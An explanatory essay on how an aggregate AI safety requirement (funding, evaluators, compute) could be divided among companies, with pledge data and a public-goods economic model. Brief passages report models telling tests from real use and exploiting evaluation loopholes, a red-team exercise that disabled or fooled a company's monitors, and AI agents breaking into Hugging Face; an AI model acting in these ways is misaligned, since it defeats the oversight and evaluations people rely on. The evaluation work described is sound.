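# Dividing a Shared AI Safety Requirement Among Companies When Only the Total Is Set

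## What it means to set a safety requirement only in aggregate

An aggregate requirement is an amount of safety provision that a group must supply as a whole, with no amount set for any single member. For the companies that build the most capable AI systems, the total could be a yearly sum for safety research, a number of qualified people to test models, or an amount of computing power that the industry reserves for safety work. A government could impose the total by law, or the companies could agree on one among themselves. In both cases, how much each company provides still has to be decided. A division rule is a formula or procedure that turns the total into an amount for each member, called the member's share.

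Most AI regulation instead imposes per-company duties, which bind every company that meets some test regardless of what the others do. For example, Illinois's Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act requires every "large frontier developer" to hire an independent third party each year, starting in 2028, to audit its compliance (National Law Review, *Illinois Enacts Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, 2026). These are developers of models above a set amount of training computation whose yearly revenue exceeds $500 million. The number of audits each year therefore depends on how many companies qualify, and nobody decided what the right total would be.

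Under an aggregate requirement, the total stays the same when a company enters or leaves the market, but the amount the other companies must do changes. It is also less clear who is accountable for a shortfall. If an industry must supply 400 evaluators and supplies only 250, no particular company is in breach until somebody divides the 400 among them. Illinois, by contrast, requires individual developers to hire an auditor, so the state's attorney general knows whom to penalise when one doesn't.

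A safety compute floor is a minimum amount or fraction of computing power that someone must reserve for safety research. "Every developer reserves 5 per cent of its computing power" is a per-company duty, even though it can sound like an industry target, because the resulting total grows and shrinks with the companies. An aggregate requirement, by contrast, would be "The industry reserves 200,000 chips". The word "aggregate" can also describe a single company's total. When Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, suggest that regulation could start at a certain aggregate amount of yearly spending on AI research or computing power, they mean the sum of one company's spending, and the resulting rules would bind only that company.

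### Why anyone would count safety by the group

The case for a group total is that companies share much of what safety work produces. *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good*, by Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues, applies the economic concept of a public good to this work. A public good is non-rival, meaning that one party's use leaves no less for others, and non-excludable, meaning that nobody can keep others from benefiting. A stable climate is a standard example. *The Benchmark Ceiling* (2026) argues that a well-designed test of frontier models is also a public good once it serves as a public standard, because one research group's use of it takes nothing from another's, and regulators and business customers benefit without having paid for it. Ten companies therefore need only one good test of this kind between them, though someone has to pay for it.

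Shared benefits also allow free riding, in which an actor benefits from what others provide while providing less itself. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) states that each actor gains when others invest in safety but would rather have them bear the cost.

The public-good description fits the results of safety work better than the resources that go into it. An evaluator testing one company's model cannot test another's at the same time, and a chip can run only so many experiments at once. Results can also stay private, since a company that receives a confidential test report can keep its contents from competitors, even if the public gains from whatever the company then fixes. So a group total makes most sense for safety work whose results other companies can use. Work on flaws particular to one company's product looks more like that company's own responsibility, and a per-company duty suits it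 well enough. Blomquist and colleagues raise a related worry about the public-good framing as a whole, warning that broad cooperation must not dilute the accountability of the leading developers.

Per-company duties also depend on shared resources. Illinois requires auditors to have demonstrated expertise in frontier model safety and no financial conflicts. But Hatheway (2026) points out in *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models* that most of the researchers who can evaluate such systems work for the laboratories that build them. The Illinois audit requirement makes companies hire from a small pool of outsiders but doesn't require anyone to enlarge it. So a legislature could want both a per-company rule requiring an audit of every developer and an aggregate rule setting a total for the number of people able to do the audits.

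### Setting the total, dividing it and delivering it

An aggregate requirement becomes actual provision in three steps (division into shares, pledging and delivery), and it can fail at each. Suppose four companies, A to D, face a requirement of 100 units of safety provision that nobody has divided among them. Each company announces whatever amount it likes, and that amount counts as its pledge whether or not it matches any share. The pledges total 55, and a year later the companies have delivered 40.

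| Company | Pledge | Delivery | Share under an equal split | Delivery short of share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 25 | 25 | 25 | 0 |
| B | 20 | 10 | 25 | 15 |
| C | 10 | 5 | 25 | 20 |
| D | 0 | 0 | 25 | 25 |
| Total | 55 | 40 | 100 | 60 |

The pledge gap is the stated need minus the sum of all pledges, here 100 − 55 = 45. The delivery gap is the sum of pledges minus what the companies actually provide, here 55 − 40 = 15. Together they make up the shortfall of 60, but they need different remedies. Inspectors and penalties could recover the 15 units that B and C promised but did not supply. They could not recover the other 45, because no company pledged them. Even D, which contributed least, broke no promise.

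An equal split would place the entire shortfall of 60 on B, C and D, but a split by revenue might place some of it on A. If A earned half of the group's revenue, its share would be 50, and it would be 25 units short despite having met its share under the equal split. So no one can say whether a company has done enough until there is a division rule. Even with a rule, the group can miss the total because members can drop out. If D goes bankrupt under an equal split, its 25 units become an orphan share, the share of a member that has left, failed or lies outside the rule's reach. A gap-filling rule, agreed in advance, determines who provides more when this happens or when pledges fall short. Without one, the group would reach only 75 even if the other three met their shares in full.

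Any rule also needs a quantity to measure, and companies will argue about how to measure it. For training compute, the computing power used to make a model, Ball and Ramakrishnan ask whether to include the computation that generates artificial training data, whether to count steps twice if a training run crashes and repeats them, and how to treat a model that keeps learning after its release. They are discussing legal thresholds, and they expect companies to game the answers to stay just below the line. A division rule would probably cause more trouble. The measurement of compute matters under a threshold mainly to companies near the line, but under a proportional rule, every unit that one company avoids counting increases every other company's share of the requirement.

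A failure in the first step, setting the total, is the hardest to see. If all four companies deliver their 25 units, both gaps are zero. But if adequate testing of that year's models takes 130 units, the industry is still 30 short, and comparing pledges with deliveries will not reveal it.

A total that is right when it is adopted can later become too low. *The Benchmark Ceiling* argues that the cost of valid evaluation rises as models improve, because testers must keep replacing tests that no longer separate strong models from stronger ones. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in the second *International AI Safety Report*, add that models now more often distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in evaluations, which makes reliable testing before release harder. A thousand hours of an evaluator's time therefore probably provides less assurance than it did two years ago. A fixed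 sum in a statute would need a schedule for revising it, and every revision would reopen the argument over who pays.

People also often call for more safety work without giving an amount. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) observes that investment in AI capabilities continues to outpace safety efforts, and calls for faster public and private investment in research. Such a call becomes an aggregate requirement only when someone attaches a quantity, a unit and a date. Until then, there is no required total to subtract pledges from, so no one can compute a pledge gap.

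### Money, evaluators and computing power

Safety spending, measured in dollars per year, is the simplest of the resources to add up. Almost anyone can provide it, including developers, cloud and chip companies, governments and philanthropies. Insurers could provide it too. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) notes that a law requiring AI firms to insure one another through a mutual would in effect push them into a joint venture on safety research. A dollar from one provider can replace a dollar from another almost perfectly, at least if the recipient can spend it freely.

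An aggregate safety requirement is hard to apply because it is unclear what counts as safety. Blomquist and colleagues describe how some safety measures also advance capabilities, while others need advanced capabilities to work at all. Training a model to follow instructions more reliably, for example, makes it both safer and a better product. A company could count the whole cost of that training as its contribution, even though it would have spent the money anyway, and the industry would then reach its total without any additional safety work.

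Evaluation capacity consists of the people, tools, compute and model access available to test AI systems for dangerous abilities or behaviour. It has no natural unit. A regulator could count qualified evaluators, hours of testing, or models tested to some standard, but each count leaves something out. Developers hold most of this capacity, but others can build some. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026) reports that New York has founded a centre at Binghamton University to evaluate advanced AI systems independently, backed by $55 million in donations and capital. That money can pay for staff and machines, but only a developer can give the centre access to its unreleased models.

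A recent test of Google's Gemini model shows how poorly these ingredients replace one another. MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) describes how the auditing organisation AVERI tested the model without showing Google the questions and without seeing the model's weights, the numerical parameters that make it up. AVERI alone decrypted and graded the answers, then gave Google a confidential report. Google could not have supplied the questions, because they were valuable only if Google did not know them. If Google had refused to run the model, AVERI could not have made up for it with more money or staff. In a case like this, the scarcest ingredient limits the result, and adding more of the others helps little.

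Computing power comes closer to being interchangeable. Analysts often count it in H100 equivalents, which express the performance of different chips in terms of one widely used Nvidia model. A reservation also needs a duration, since ten thousand chips provide far less computing over a weekend than over a year. Governments can contribute what the Ada Lovelace Institute calls public compute, such as hardware, vouchers for private cloud services, or access to publicly funded supercomputers. But an outside cluster is of limited use for studying a proprietary model if the developer will not let the weights leave its own machines.

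How much compute a floor would reserve depends heavily on who owns the chips. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* estimates that Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI together had about 20 to 30 per cent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. Google and Meta owned about a third, but as a first guess their frontier laboratories used only half of that, or some 15 per cent of the world total. The five laboratories would then have roughly 35 to 45 per cent. A 5 per cent floor on their compute alone would reserve around 2 per cent of the world's supply. To reserve 5 per cent of the world's supply, a regulator would have to require more than a tenth of the five laboratories' compute, or extend the floor to cloud companies and other owners.

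Checking delivery should be easier for chips than for money or people. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) lists the amount of compute, and its allocation to training or inference (the running of finished models), among the things inspectors could verify now or soon. Those checks would confirm that a company had set the chips aside, but not that it was using them for safety research, because safety experiments involve both training and inference, as does a laboratory's other work.

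A company may offer staff, computing power or model access instead of money. If the total is set in dollars, someone must price these contributions, and a cloud company with idle chips will want its computing power valued at the list price rather than the cost of the electricity. Model access has no market price. An industry could therefore reach a single dollar total while evaluators still lacked the models they needed to test, so a workable requirement would probably need separate totals for contributions that money cannot buy, such as model access.

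### Whether any AI law sets an industry total

No American AI law sets a safety requirement only in aggregate. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, and the Illinois act all bind developers individually. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) summarizes the three as dealing with transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. The Future of Privacy Forum's *SB 53 RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2026) finds that the California and New York laws use the same compute benchmark and $500 million revenue threshold, so they reach largely the same companies. The RAISE Act, as published by the New York State Senate, does state that "collective safety will depend in part on frontier developers taking due care", but its duties fall on individual developers. The European Union's AI Act likewise places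 its duties on individual providers and users of AI systems.

Proposals in Washington follow the same pattern. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, early December 2026) compares three federal bills, none of them yet law. Each would set up a new regulator and a regime for evaluating advanced models. One would place government evaluators inside the companies, while the other two would rely on independent organisations. The White House has separately given frontier developers until 31 December to hire external safety auditors. Under a draft bill from Anthropic, summarised in Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), registered outside evaluators would regularly review each large developer. All of these measures would increase the demand for evaluators.

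The nearest thing to a divided total is a minor provision of the RAISE Act. Large developers must file disclosure statements with New York's Department of Financial Services, and they will pay a pro rata assessment to defray the department's cost of administering that duty, according to the Cybersecurity Law Report's *Preparing for Compliance With the NY Raise Act*. This is an assessed contribution, meaning a payment that is set by a division rule and that the member is obliged to make. Unlike pledges, it has a common cost, a proportional split and a legal debt for each company. But it covers the cost of running a disclosure office, and it doesn't fund safety research or reserve chips.

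## What AI companies have pledged and what has been delivered

Apart from New York's small assessment, AI companies decide for themselves what to contribute to outside safety work. They have given money to research funds, let outside evaluators test some of their models, and promised computing power. None appears to have published a formula for these amounts, and hardly anyone has said in advance how much the work would need.

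### Money for outside research

In October 2023, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI created the AI Safety Fund through their joint industry body, the Frontier Model Forum, to pay independent researchers to develop new ways of testing advanced models. The other donors were Jaan Tallinn, Eric Schmidt, and the Packard and Patrick J. McGovern foundations. OpenAI's *Frontier Model Forum updates* (2023) puts the total from all eight at "over $10 million" but does not break it down by donor, and a footnote adds that the Packard Foundation had yet to commit its money formally. The companies argued that rapid advances in capabilities called for new academic research into safety, but they did not estimate how much research was needed or what it would cost. So nobody can calculate a pledge gap for the fund, or tell whether any one of the eight gave a lot or a little.

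The partners described the $10 million as initial funding and expected others to contribute. The Frontier Model Forum still describes the fund as a "$10 million+" initiative on its *AI Safety Fund* page, which lists news up to December 2025, so any later donors probably added little.

The fund awarded its money slowly. The first round of grants began in April 2024. The Frontier Model Forum asked for proposals for a second round late that year and named 11 recipients in December 2025 in its *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees*. They received more than $5 million in total, or over $450,000 each on average. The Forum had more than 100 proposals to choose from, which suggests that grants were limited more by funding than by a lack of ideas, although some of the rejected proposals probably didn't deserve a grant. In June 2025, before the second-round recipients were named, the fund's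 administrator, the Meridian Institute, announced that it was closing, and the Forum took over management of the fund. The fund still had some of its original money left to award.

The grants have paid for tests that any developer can use. One of them, the Virology Capabilities Test by the non-profit SecureBio, assesses whether a model could help someone do dangerous work with viruses. The Frontier Model Forum's *Latest from the FMF* lists it among several biological benchmarks that the fund supported.

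The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that studies the risks of advanced models, runs a larger fund called the Alignment Project. It supports alignment research, which tries to make AI systems act as their developers intend. In February 2026 the UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development* put the fund at over £27 million, including £5.6 million, or about a fifth, from OpenAI. Microsoft joined at the same time, but the announcement does not give its amount. The institute lists 16 backers, among them Anthropic, Amazon Web Services, three other British and Canadian public research funders and several philanthropies, also without amounts. OpenAI's is therefore the only company contribution whose size outsiders can judge.

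OpenAI also gave up control over how the Institute would spend the money. OpenAI explains in *Advancing independent research on AI alignment* that its $7.5 million grant does not influence the selection process and only allows the Institute to fund more of the projects that experts had already approved. A company that owed an assessed contribution would be in much the same position, except that it could not choose the amount.

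The UK AI Security Institute has awarded the whole £27 million to more than 60 projects, but it has not delivered a second round. The February announcement said that one would open in the summer of 2026. The Institute's page *The Alignment Project* later stated that applications were closed and that it was "unlikely to run a similar program in 2026", although it expected to offer other academic grants. The backers had pledged money for only one round, so they broke no promise. But alignment research needs funding every year, and a one-off pledge, even when paid in full, does not settle how much the donor will give the next year.

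Companies also fund research individually. Anthropic, for example, has launched a $5 million programme for independent research into how AI affects the wellbeing of its users. Grantees receive money, access to Anthropic's models and technical help, and any developer will be able to use the evaluations they build. This would not count as safety spending under a rule that covered only catastrophic risks, but a broader rule might credit Anthropic with the full amount, and perhaps with the value of the model access too.

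### Who pays for evaluators

Philanthropies have paid for much of the independent evaluation of AI models. One of the main recipients is METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), an American non-profit that tests what AI systems can do without human help. In October 2024 the Audacious Project, a group of donors housed at TED, committed about $38 million to METR and the research institute RAND. According to RAND (2024), the money was for evaluation tools and for testing each new generation of models before release. That grant is almost four times the size of the original AI Safety Fund. Epoch AI, which builds benchmarks and collects data on the industry, also receives philanthropic money. Its *Funders* page lists $22.7 million from the philanthropic funder Coefficient Giving in October 2026.

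Donors are funding evaluations for a public regulator, the European Union's AI Office. Founders Pledge, a charity that directs donations, states that the Office has a mandate to enforce safety standards but lacks the capacity. The charity lists grants of $500,000 to the non-profit FAR.AI and $200,000 to Apart Research to evaluate whether models manipulate people. FAR.AI's evaluations are intended for the Office's use.

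METR has come closest to stating a need in dollars. It wrote in its *November 2025 progress report* (2025) that its three main lines of work (measuring capabilities, assessing risks and studying how to monitor AI systems) could each make excellent use of about $5 million in 2026, or about $15 million in total for one organisation. This is a fundraising target, and METR did not suggest which companies or donors should provide the money.

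The companies could not simply have split the bill for METR's risk assessments, because METR accepts no compensation for them. It does accept access to models and free tokens, the units of text by which companies charge for using a model. It also turns away donations from employees of the leading AI companies. Its founder, Beth Barnes, once described a looser policy in *ElizabethBarnes's quick takes*, under which METR would take such donations if they came from outside senior management and made up less than half of its funding. To pay for METR's work under a division rule, the industry would probably have to send the money through a body that the companies did not control, and persuade METR that this was independent enough.

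Hiring is also a constraint. Business Standard's *What is METR, the US-based nonprofit evaluating frontier AI systems?* reports that Barnes told Business Insider that METR has struggled to hire enough researchers even after successful fundraising. In her earlier post, she wrote that METR's fundraising limits its recruitment because AI companies offer such high pay. So a company can give to an evaluation fund while raising evaluators' salaries by hiring them itself. If the number of qualified people grows slowly, part of any new money will go into higher salaries for the people who already do the work.

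The companies have mainly contributed access. For its first Frontier Risk Report, published in May 2026, METR studied the most capable internal models of Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, along with unpublished information about how the companies used them. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) describes how one of its researchers also spent several weeks inside Anthropic playing a misbehaving AI system, and disabled or fooled the company's existing monitors with modest effort.

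### Days promised and days received

Companies can also provide less access than evaluators need. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets. Two METR staff and a researcher from Redwood Research, another non-profit, investigated. They worked on OpenAI's premises for six days in total, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that OpenAI at first allowed only two days, then invited them back twice.

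Three investigators had six days on site, or at most 18 person-days. The agents they were investigating had exchanged more than 70,000 messages, according to noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident*, or nearly 3,900 per person-day. The investigators therefore left much of the reading to other AI agents. Ryan Greenblatt, one of the investigators, later wrote that the output of these AI agents was often wrong, overconfident or missing key details. More days or more people would have let the investigators check more of it by hand.

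SecureBio's pre-release test of OpenAI's Astra model is one of the few cases with figures for the time needed, pledged and delivered. According to AEF-1, a voluntary standard for evaluators, an independent evaluation often needs at least 20 business days. OpenAI agreed to five days. SecureBio reduced the scope of its work and received four, according to its statement, which NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* describes.

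| | Business days |
|---|---|
| Need under AEF-1 | 20 |
| Agreed with OpenAI | 5 |
| Received | 4 |
| Pledge gap | 15 |
| Delivery gap | 1 |

Even if OpenAI had given SecureBio all the time it agreed to, SecureBio would have had only a quarter of the time the standard recommends. Dave Kasten of Palisade Research, which studies what AI systems can do, told NPR that companies often give outside evaluators just 10 to 14 days' notice to test a model before its public release. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, attributed the short notice to the companies' bargaining power, since an evaluator that rejects a company's terms gets no access.

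### The embedded evaluators

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, pledged to place independent evaluators inside his company with access like an employee's. Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, promised the same on 12 September. Both pledges described a level of access that people could later judge the companies against, though neither was a share of an industry total.

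In the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), more than 100 researchers and heads of organisations then asked that AI companies neither own nor govern the evaluators, that the evaluators have no other significant business with the companies, and that no payment depend on the findings. These conditions still allow a company to pay a fixed fee. They also call for each company to use several evaluation organisations with different expertise, which would multiply the number of people required. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that embedding evaluators may achieve little if they get too little access or too few resources. Apollo, which tests whether models deceive their developers, has an interest in this point because it sells or supplies the service.

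Anthropic chose the consulting firm Accenture as its first embedded evaluator. NPR reports that Accenture's staff will have employee-like access, but also that the firm works with another part of Anthropic to promote its AI tools to businesses. That work is in tension with the letter's condition on other business. However, a large consulting firm can supply more staff than a small non-profit can, and an industry short of evaluators may accept less independence to get enough of them.

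On 29 September, executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, SpaceXAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator", among other things. CNBC's *AI's quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reports that nobody had settled how to fund these evaluators, how much access they would have or whom they would report to. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, told CNBC that the problem was partly money, because evaluators need a viable business model. The Accord does not commit any of the six companies to help train or pay for more evaluators.

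OpenAI announced its first arrangements, agreements with four organisations, on 16 November in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. The terms differ widely (Mother Jones; ITPro, *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*; Mowshowitz, 2026, *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*).

| Assessor | Subject | Reported terms |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could covertly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would detect it | Six people for four months; OpenAI selects the staff they may speak to |
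| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning (training by reward), and the company's monitoring | Narrower than the assessment METR had proposed in October |
| Transluce | What OpenAI's own alignment evaluations miss | Only models, documents and researchers that OpenAI has approved in advance |
| Goodfire | The inner workings of models during training | Findings go mainly to OpenAI's own researchers |

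Apollo's team alone amounts to two person-years of work, compared with 18 person-days for the Hugging Face investigation. The assessors will also see unreleased models, training data and source code that few outsiders have seen. But OpenAI can withhold information from Apollo for reasons of security, intellectual property or technical difficulty. Apollo can publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, points out in Head Topics' *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that none of the assessors can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages, and that only two of the four seem able to talk to employees. OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet, that assessors can ask to speak to more people,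 and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

Whether OpenAI has kept its promise depends on which promise is meant. The company presented the four agreements as support for its commitments under the Accord, which calls only for an independent auditor or evaluator, and it has probably met that standard. Mowshowitz, a writer on AI policy, welcomes the programme and its choice of partners but concludes that it doesn't meet Altman's pledge of employee-level access, which OpenAI's announcement did not mention. His reading seems right, at least for this first phase, because the partners can speak only to approved staff.

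Evaluators also depend on staff who are willing to talk to them. In October OpenAI dismissed three employees, saying they had violated its policies on sensitive company information. Two of them believe they were dismissed over how they had communicated with outside evaluators, and one said former colleagues were now afraid to speak. OpenAI disputes this account, CNBC reports.

### How many evaluators the industry needs

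Demand for evaluators will grow again in 2028, when Illinois's yearly audits begin to draw on the same small pool of experts. Other laws will add less demand. The EU's AI Act recommends that large developers use outside evaluators but does not require it. According to a summary by the lawyer Jonathan Tam, Connecticut's new law focuses on internal reporting and whistleblower protection.

Nobody appears to have published an estimate of how many evaluators all of this would take. The nearest figure is for supply. Andrew Freedman, who heads Fathom, a non-profit that promotes independent verification of AI companies, told NPR that the field consists of a few dozen organisations worldwide. Apollo's agreement allows a rough estimate of part of the demand. If each of the Accord's six signatories hosted four teams of six people all year, they would need 144 full-time evaluators (6 × 4 × 6). That excludes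 the Illinois audits, pre-release tests by other groups, and every company outside the Accord. Four teams may also be too many for some signatories and too few for others. A regulator would need a better estimate, based on the number of models and the time each test takes, but even a crude one would give the companies a total to divide.

### Computing power

OpenAI made the clearest compute pledge in 2023, promising 20 per cent of the computing power it had secured to research on keeping future AI systems under control. Jan Leike, a former safety researcher at the company, later claimed that it had not kept the promise. The Decoder's *OpenAI gives US government early access to new frontier AI models* reports that chief executive Sam Altman reaffirmed a commitment of at least 20 per cent of the company's computing resources in 2024. OpenAI does not appear to have released usage figures since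 then that would show whether it kept its commitment.

The two versions of the pledge could differ greatly in size. Suppose a company has 100 units of computing power when it promises a fifth of what it has secured, and 500 units three years later. Under the first wording it must reserve 20 units, or 4 per cent of what it now has. Under the second it must reserve 100. The purpose also changed, because "safety measures", The Decoder's phrase for the later commitment, could include the filters and monitoring that a company runs on its commercial products anyway. A company could meet that version without giving its alignment researchers any more chips. Under either wording, the pledge was a safety compute floor that one company set for itself, and it did not determine how much Google or Anthropic should reserve.

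Companies also provide computing power to evaluators but rarely disclose how much. OpenAI has promised Apollo the computing power it needs for independent testing, and several developers give METR free tokens. Nobody can add these in-kind contributions to a total without knowing the amounts.

A much larger pledge of compute, made for scientific research rather than safety, shows what companies can offer when a government asks. On 8 October 2026, the White House announced that eleven companies would support the Genesis Mission, a US Department of Energy programme to apply AI to scientific research, with $2.4 billion in AI tools and computing credits. MeriTalk, a government technology news service, lists the amounts.

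| Company | Pledge ($ million) | Portion of total |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | 1,000 | 41.7% |
| AMD | 500 | 20.8% |
| OpenAI | 200 | 8.3% |
| Anthropic, Google | 150 each | 6.3% each |
| AMP, Emerald AI | 100 each | 4.2% each |
| Amazon Web Services, Armada, Crusoe, Micron | 50 each | 2.1% each |

The companies published no formula, and it is hard to think of one that would produce these amounts. Amazon Web Services pledged the same amount as Crusoe, a specialised cloud company many times smaller, and Google pledged the same as Anthropic. Each company seems to have chosen its own round number, with the chip makers pledging the most. The $2.4 billion total is the sum of the pledges rather than a target to be divided, so Microsoft and Meta, which are not on the list, had no share to provide.

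The real size of the pledges is also uncertain. The Vanguard USA points out that they consist of credits and tools instead of cash, and that the White House's fact sheet does not explain how the companies valued them, over what period they will deliver them, or how the agencies will share them. Amazon's cloud division did specify a period, pledging up to $50 million over three years. If the agencies use only half of the credits, Amazon will have provided $25 million.

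OpenAI's $200 million is nevertheless about 27 times its grant to the Alignment Project. This ratio may overstate the difference, because a dollar of credit could cost OpenAI much less than a dollar to provide, and the comparison leaves out whatever OpenAI spends on safety internally. Even so, the $200 million makes it difficult to argue that a safety fund of $10 million or £27 million is near the most these companies could afford together. Compute credits would suit some safety work well, such as large academic experiments on models whose weights are public. They would help METR or SecureBio less, because those organisations need more staff and more days with unreleased models.

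### Checking pledges from outside

A public promise gives outsiders a standard for judging a company. Critics could compare OpenAI's November programme with what Altman had said publicly two months earlier, and Leike could measure the company against its 20 per cent pledge. A company that promises nothing avoids this criticism, so counting broken pledges would rank it above one that promised a great deal and delivered half of it.

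Adding announcements together causes other errors. OpenAI and the UK government both announced the same £5.6 million, and the £27 million already includes it. One contribution can also serve several promises, so a count of promises kept could exceed the number of contributions made. In 2023 the four founders of the AI Safety Fund presented it as an important part of fulfilling an earlier voluntary commitment to the White House to help outsiders find flaws in their systems. OpenAI later presented its four assessors as support for the Accord in a similar way.

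Readers also can't tell from an announcement what a company would have done anyway. OpenAI writes that it invests heavily in its own alignment research, but its announcement of the Alignment Project grant gives no amount for that work. If the company moved $7.5 million from its internal safety budget to the grant, the industry total would stay the same. Detecting such a transfer would require the company's safety budgets from before and after the pledge.

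Recipients often provide better records than donors do. SecureBio disclosed how many days it was due and how many it got, because AEF-1 includes questions about the conditions under which evaluators work. A regulator could require the same disclosure from anyone who receives money, staff, computing power or access under an aggregate requirement, and compare the answers with the companies' reports. But it could not rely on recipients alone. METR has disclosed that its free use of the companies' products and its work with unpublished models give it an incentive to stay on good terms with those companies.

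## Why voluntary contributions fall short in theory

A company can value safety work, keep every pledge it makes, and still contribute less than the industry as a whole would want. The standard economic explanation is that the company pays the full cost of its contribution but gets only part of the benefit, so it stops contributing while further work would still be worth the money to the industry.

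### The public-goods model

*An Economic Theory of Alliances* (Olson and Zeckhauser, 1966) works out this reasoning for countries that share a defence and tests it on NATO spending. In its model, each country decides how much to spend given what its allies spend. Defence that an ally pays for is free to the other members, so it affects them much as a rise in income would. A country can keep its old level of protection and buy more of other things, and it will usually cut its own military budget somewhat. The alliance settles where no country wants to change its spending, given what the others spend.

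At that point the alliance has too little defence, and the member that values it most pays a larger share of the cost than it receives of the benefits. Zeckhauser (2015) later explained the uneven burden in terms of size. Other things being equal, a member twice as big gains twice as much from each additional unit, so it keeps buying after smaller members have stopped. Olson and Zeckhauser illustrate this with two imaginary countries that face the same costs, Big Atlantis and Little Atlantis. Alone, each would buy some defence. Once they are allied, Big Atlantis buys more than Little Atlantis would have bought alone, so Little Atlantis buys none. This extreme result ignores income effects, which are changes in how much defence a country wants as it becomes better or worse off. With income effects, the smaller country may contribute something, but still less than in proportion to its size.

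Paul Samuelson stated in 1954 that a group provides the efficient amount of a shared good when the sum of what its members would pay for one more unit equals the cost of that unit. A member acting alone compares the cost only with what the unit is worth to itself. If another safety study costs $1 million and is worth $200,000 to each of ten companies, together they value it at twice its cost, but none of them will buy it alone.

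### An example with two firms

Suppose that a large and a small AI firm both benefit from the total amount of safety provision, G. Each firm gains v√G, where v measures how much it values safety, and pays 1 for every unit it provides itself. Because of the square root, each additional unit is worth less than the one before. The large firm has v = 20, and the small firm has v = 10.

One more unit is worth v/(2√G) to a firm, and the firm will pay for units until this value falls to 1. The large firm therefore wants a total of 100 and the small firm wants 25. Once the large firm has provided its 100, another unit would be worth only 10/(2 × 10) = 0.5 to the small firm, so the small firm provides nothing. Samuelson's condition sets the sum of the two firms' values for one more unit equal to 1, so (20 + 10)/(2√G) = 1, which gives √G = 15 and an efficient total of 225.

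| Arrangement | Large firm provides | Small firm provides | Total | Large firm's net gain | Small firm's net gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary | 100 | 0 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Small firm must provide 40 | 60 | 40 | 100 | 140 | 60 |
| 225, split by benefit | 150 | 75 | 225 | 150 | 75 |
| 225, split 185 to 40 | 185 | 40 | 225 | 115 | 110 |

Voluntary provision is less than half of the efficient total, but the firms' joint net gain is only 25 lower (200 instead of 225), because the last units are worth little more than they cost. The loss to everyone else may be much bigger. If the public also gains 30√G from the firms' safety work, the valuations sum to 60 and the efficient total rises to 900, but the two firms would still stop at 225 even if they cooperated perfectly with each other.

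The example also shows why firms may resist a division that looks fair. Splitting the 225 in proportion to benefit requires the small firm to contribute 75, which leaves it worse off than when it contributed nothing. Both firms are better off than under the voluntary outcome only if the small firm contributes between 25 and 50.

According to Olson and Zeckhauser, members would voluntarily choose the efficient amount if they shared the cost of each additional unit in the same ratio as its benefits. Here the large firm would pay two thirds of the cost of every unit and the small firm one third, and both would choose 225 units. But it is difficult to find out how much each firm values safety, because a firm has a reason to understate that value if its answer determines how much it pays.

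### Forcing one firm to contribute

A regulator that saw the small firm contributing nothing might order it to provide 40 units. But the large firm still wants a total of 100, so it cuts its own provision to 60. The order shifts 40 units of provision from the large firm to the small one and adds no safety. Economists call this crowding out, and in this example it is complete for any order up to 100 units.

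Peter Warr (1983) and Theodore Bergstrom, Lawrence Blume and Hal Varian (1986) proved a general version, known as the neutrality result. If a government moves income from some contributors to others, and takes from nobody more than they were already contributing, the total stays the same because each contributor changes their contribution by the amount they gained or lost. The example differs slightly, because the small firm was not contributing before the order. The large firm's cutback fully offsets the small firm's contribution only because the formula contains no income effects. If the large firm spent some of its saving on safety, the total would rise above 100, though by less than 40.

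Crowding out depends on assumptions that AI companies may not meet, most obviously that the large firm is free to cut back. In the last row of the table, the small firm provides 40, as it does under the regulator's order, but the large firm must provide 185, so the total reaches 225. A division rule that covers every major contributor can therefore succeed even when an order to one company does not.

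The model also assumes that a company cares only about the total. Olson and Zeckhauser point out that military forces can also serve purely national purposes. They give the example of Portugal, which raised troops to suppress the independence movement in Angola and may have strengthened NATO as a result. Such private benefits make the shortfall smaller and the burden more even. Safety work that improves a company's own product also brings private benefits. The theory therefore predicts the worst shortfall for work that mostly benefits others, such as public tests and research on problems that no customer has noticed yet.

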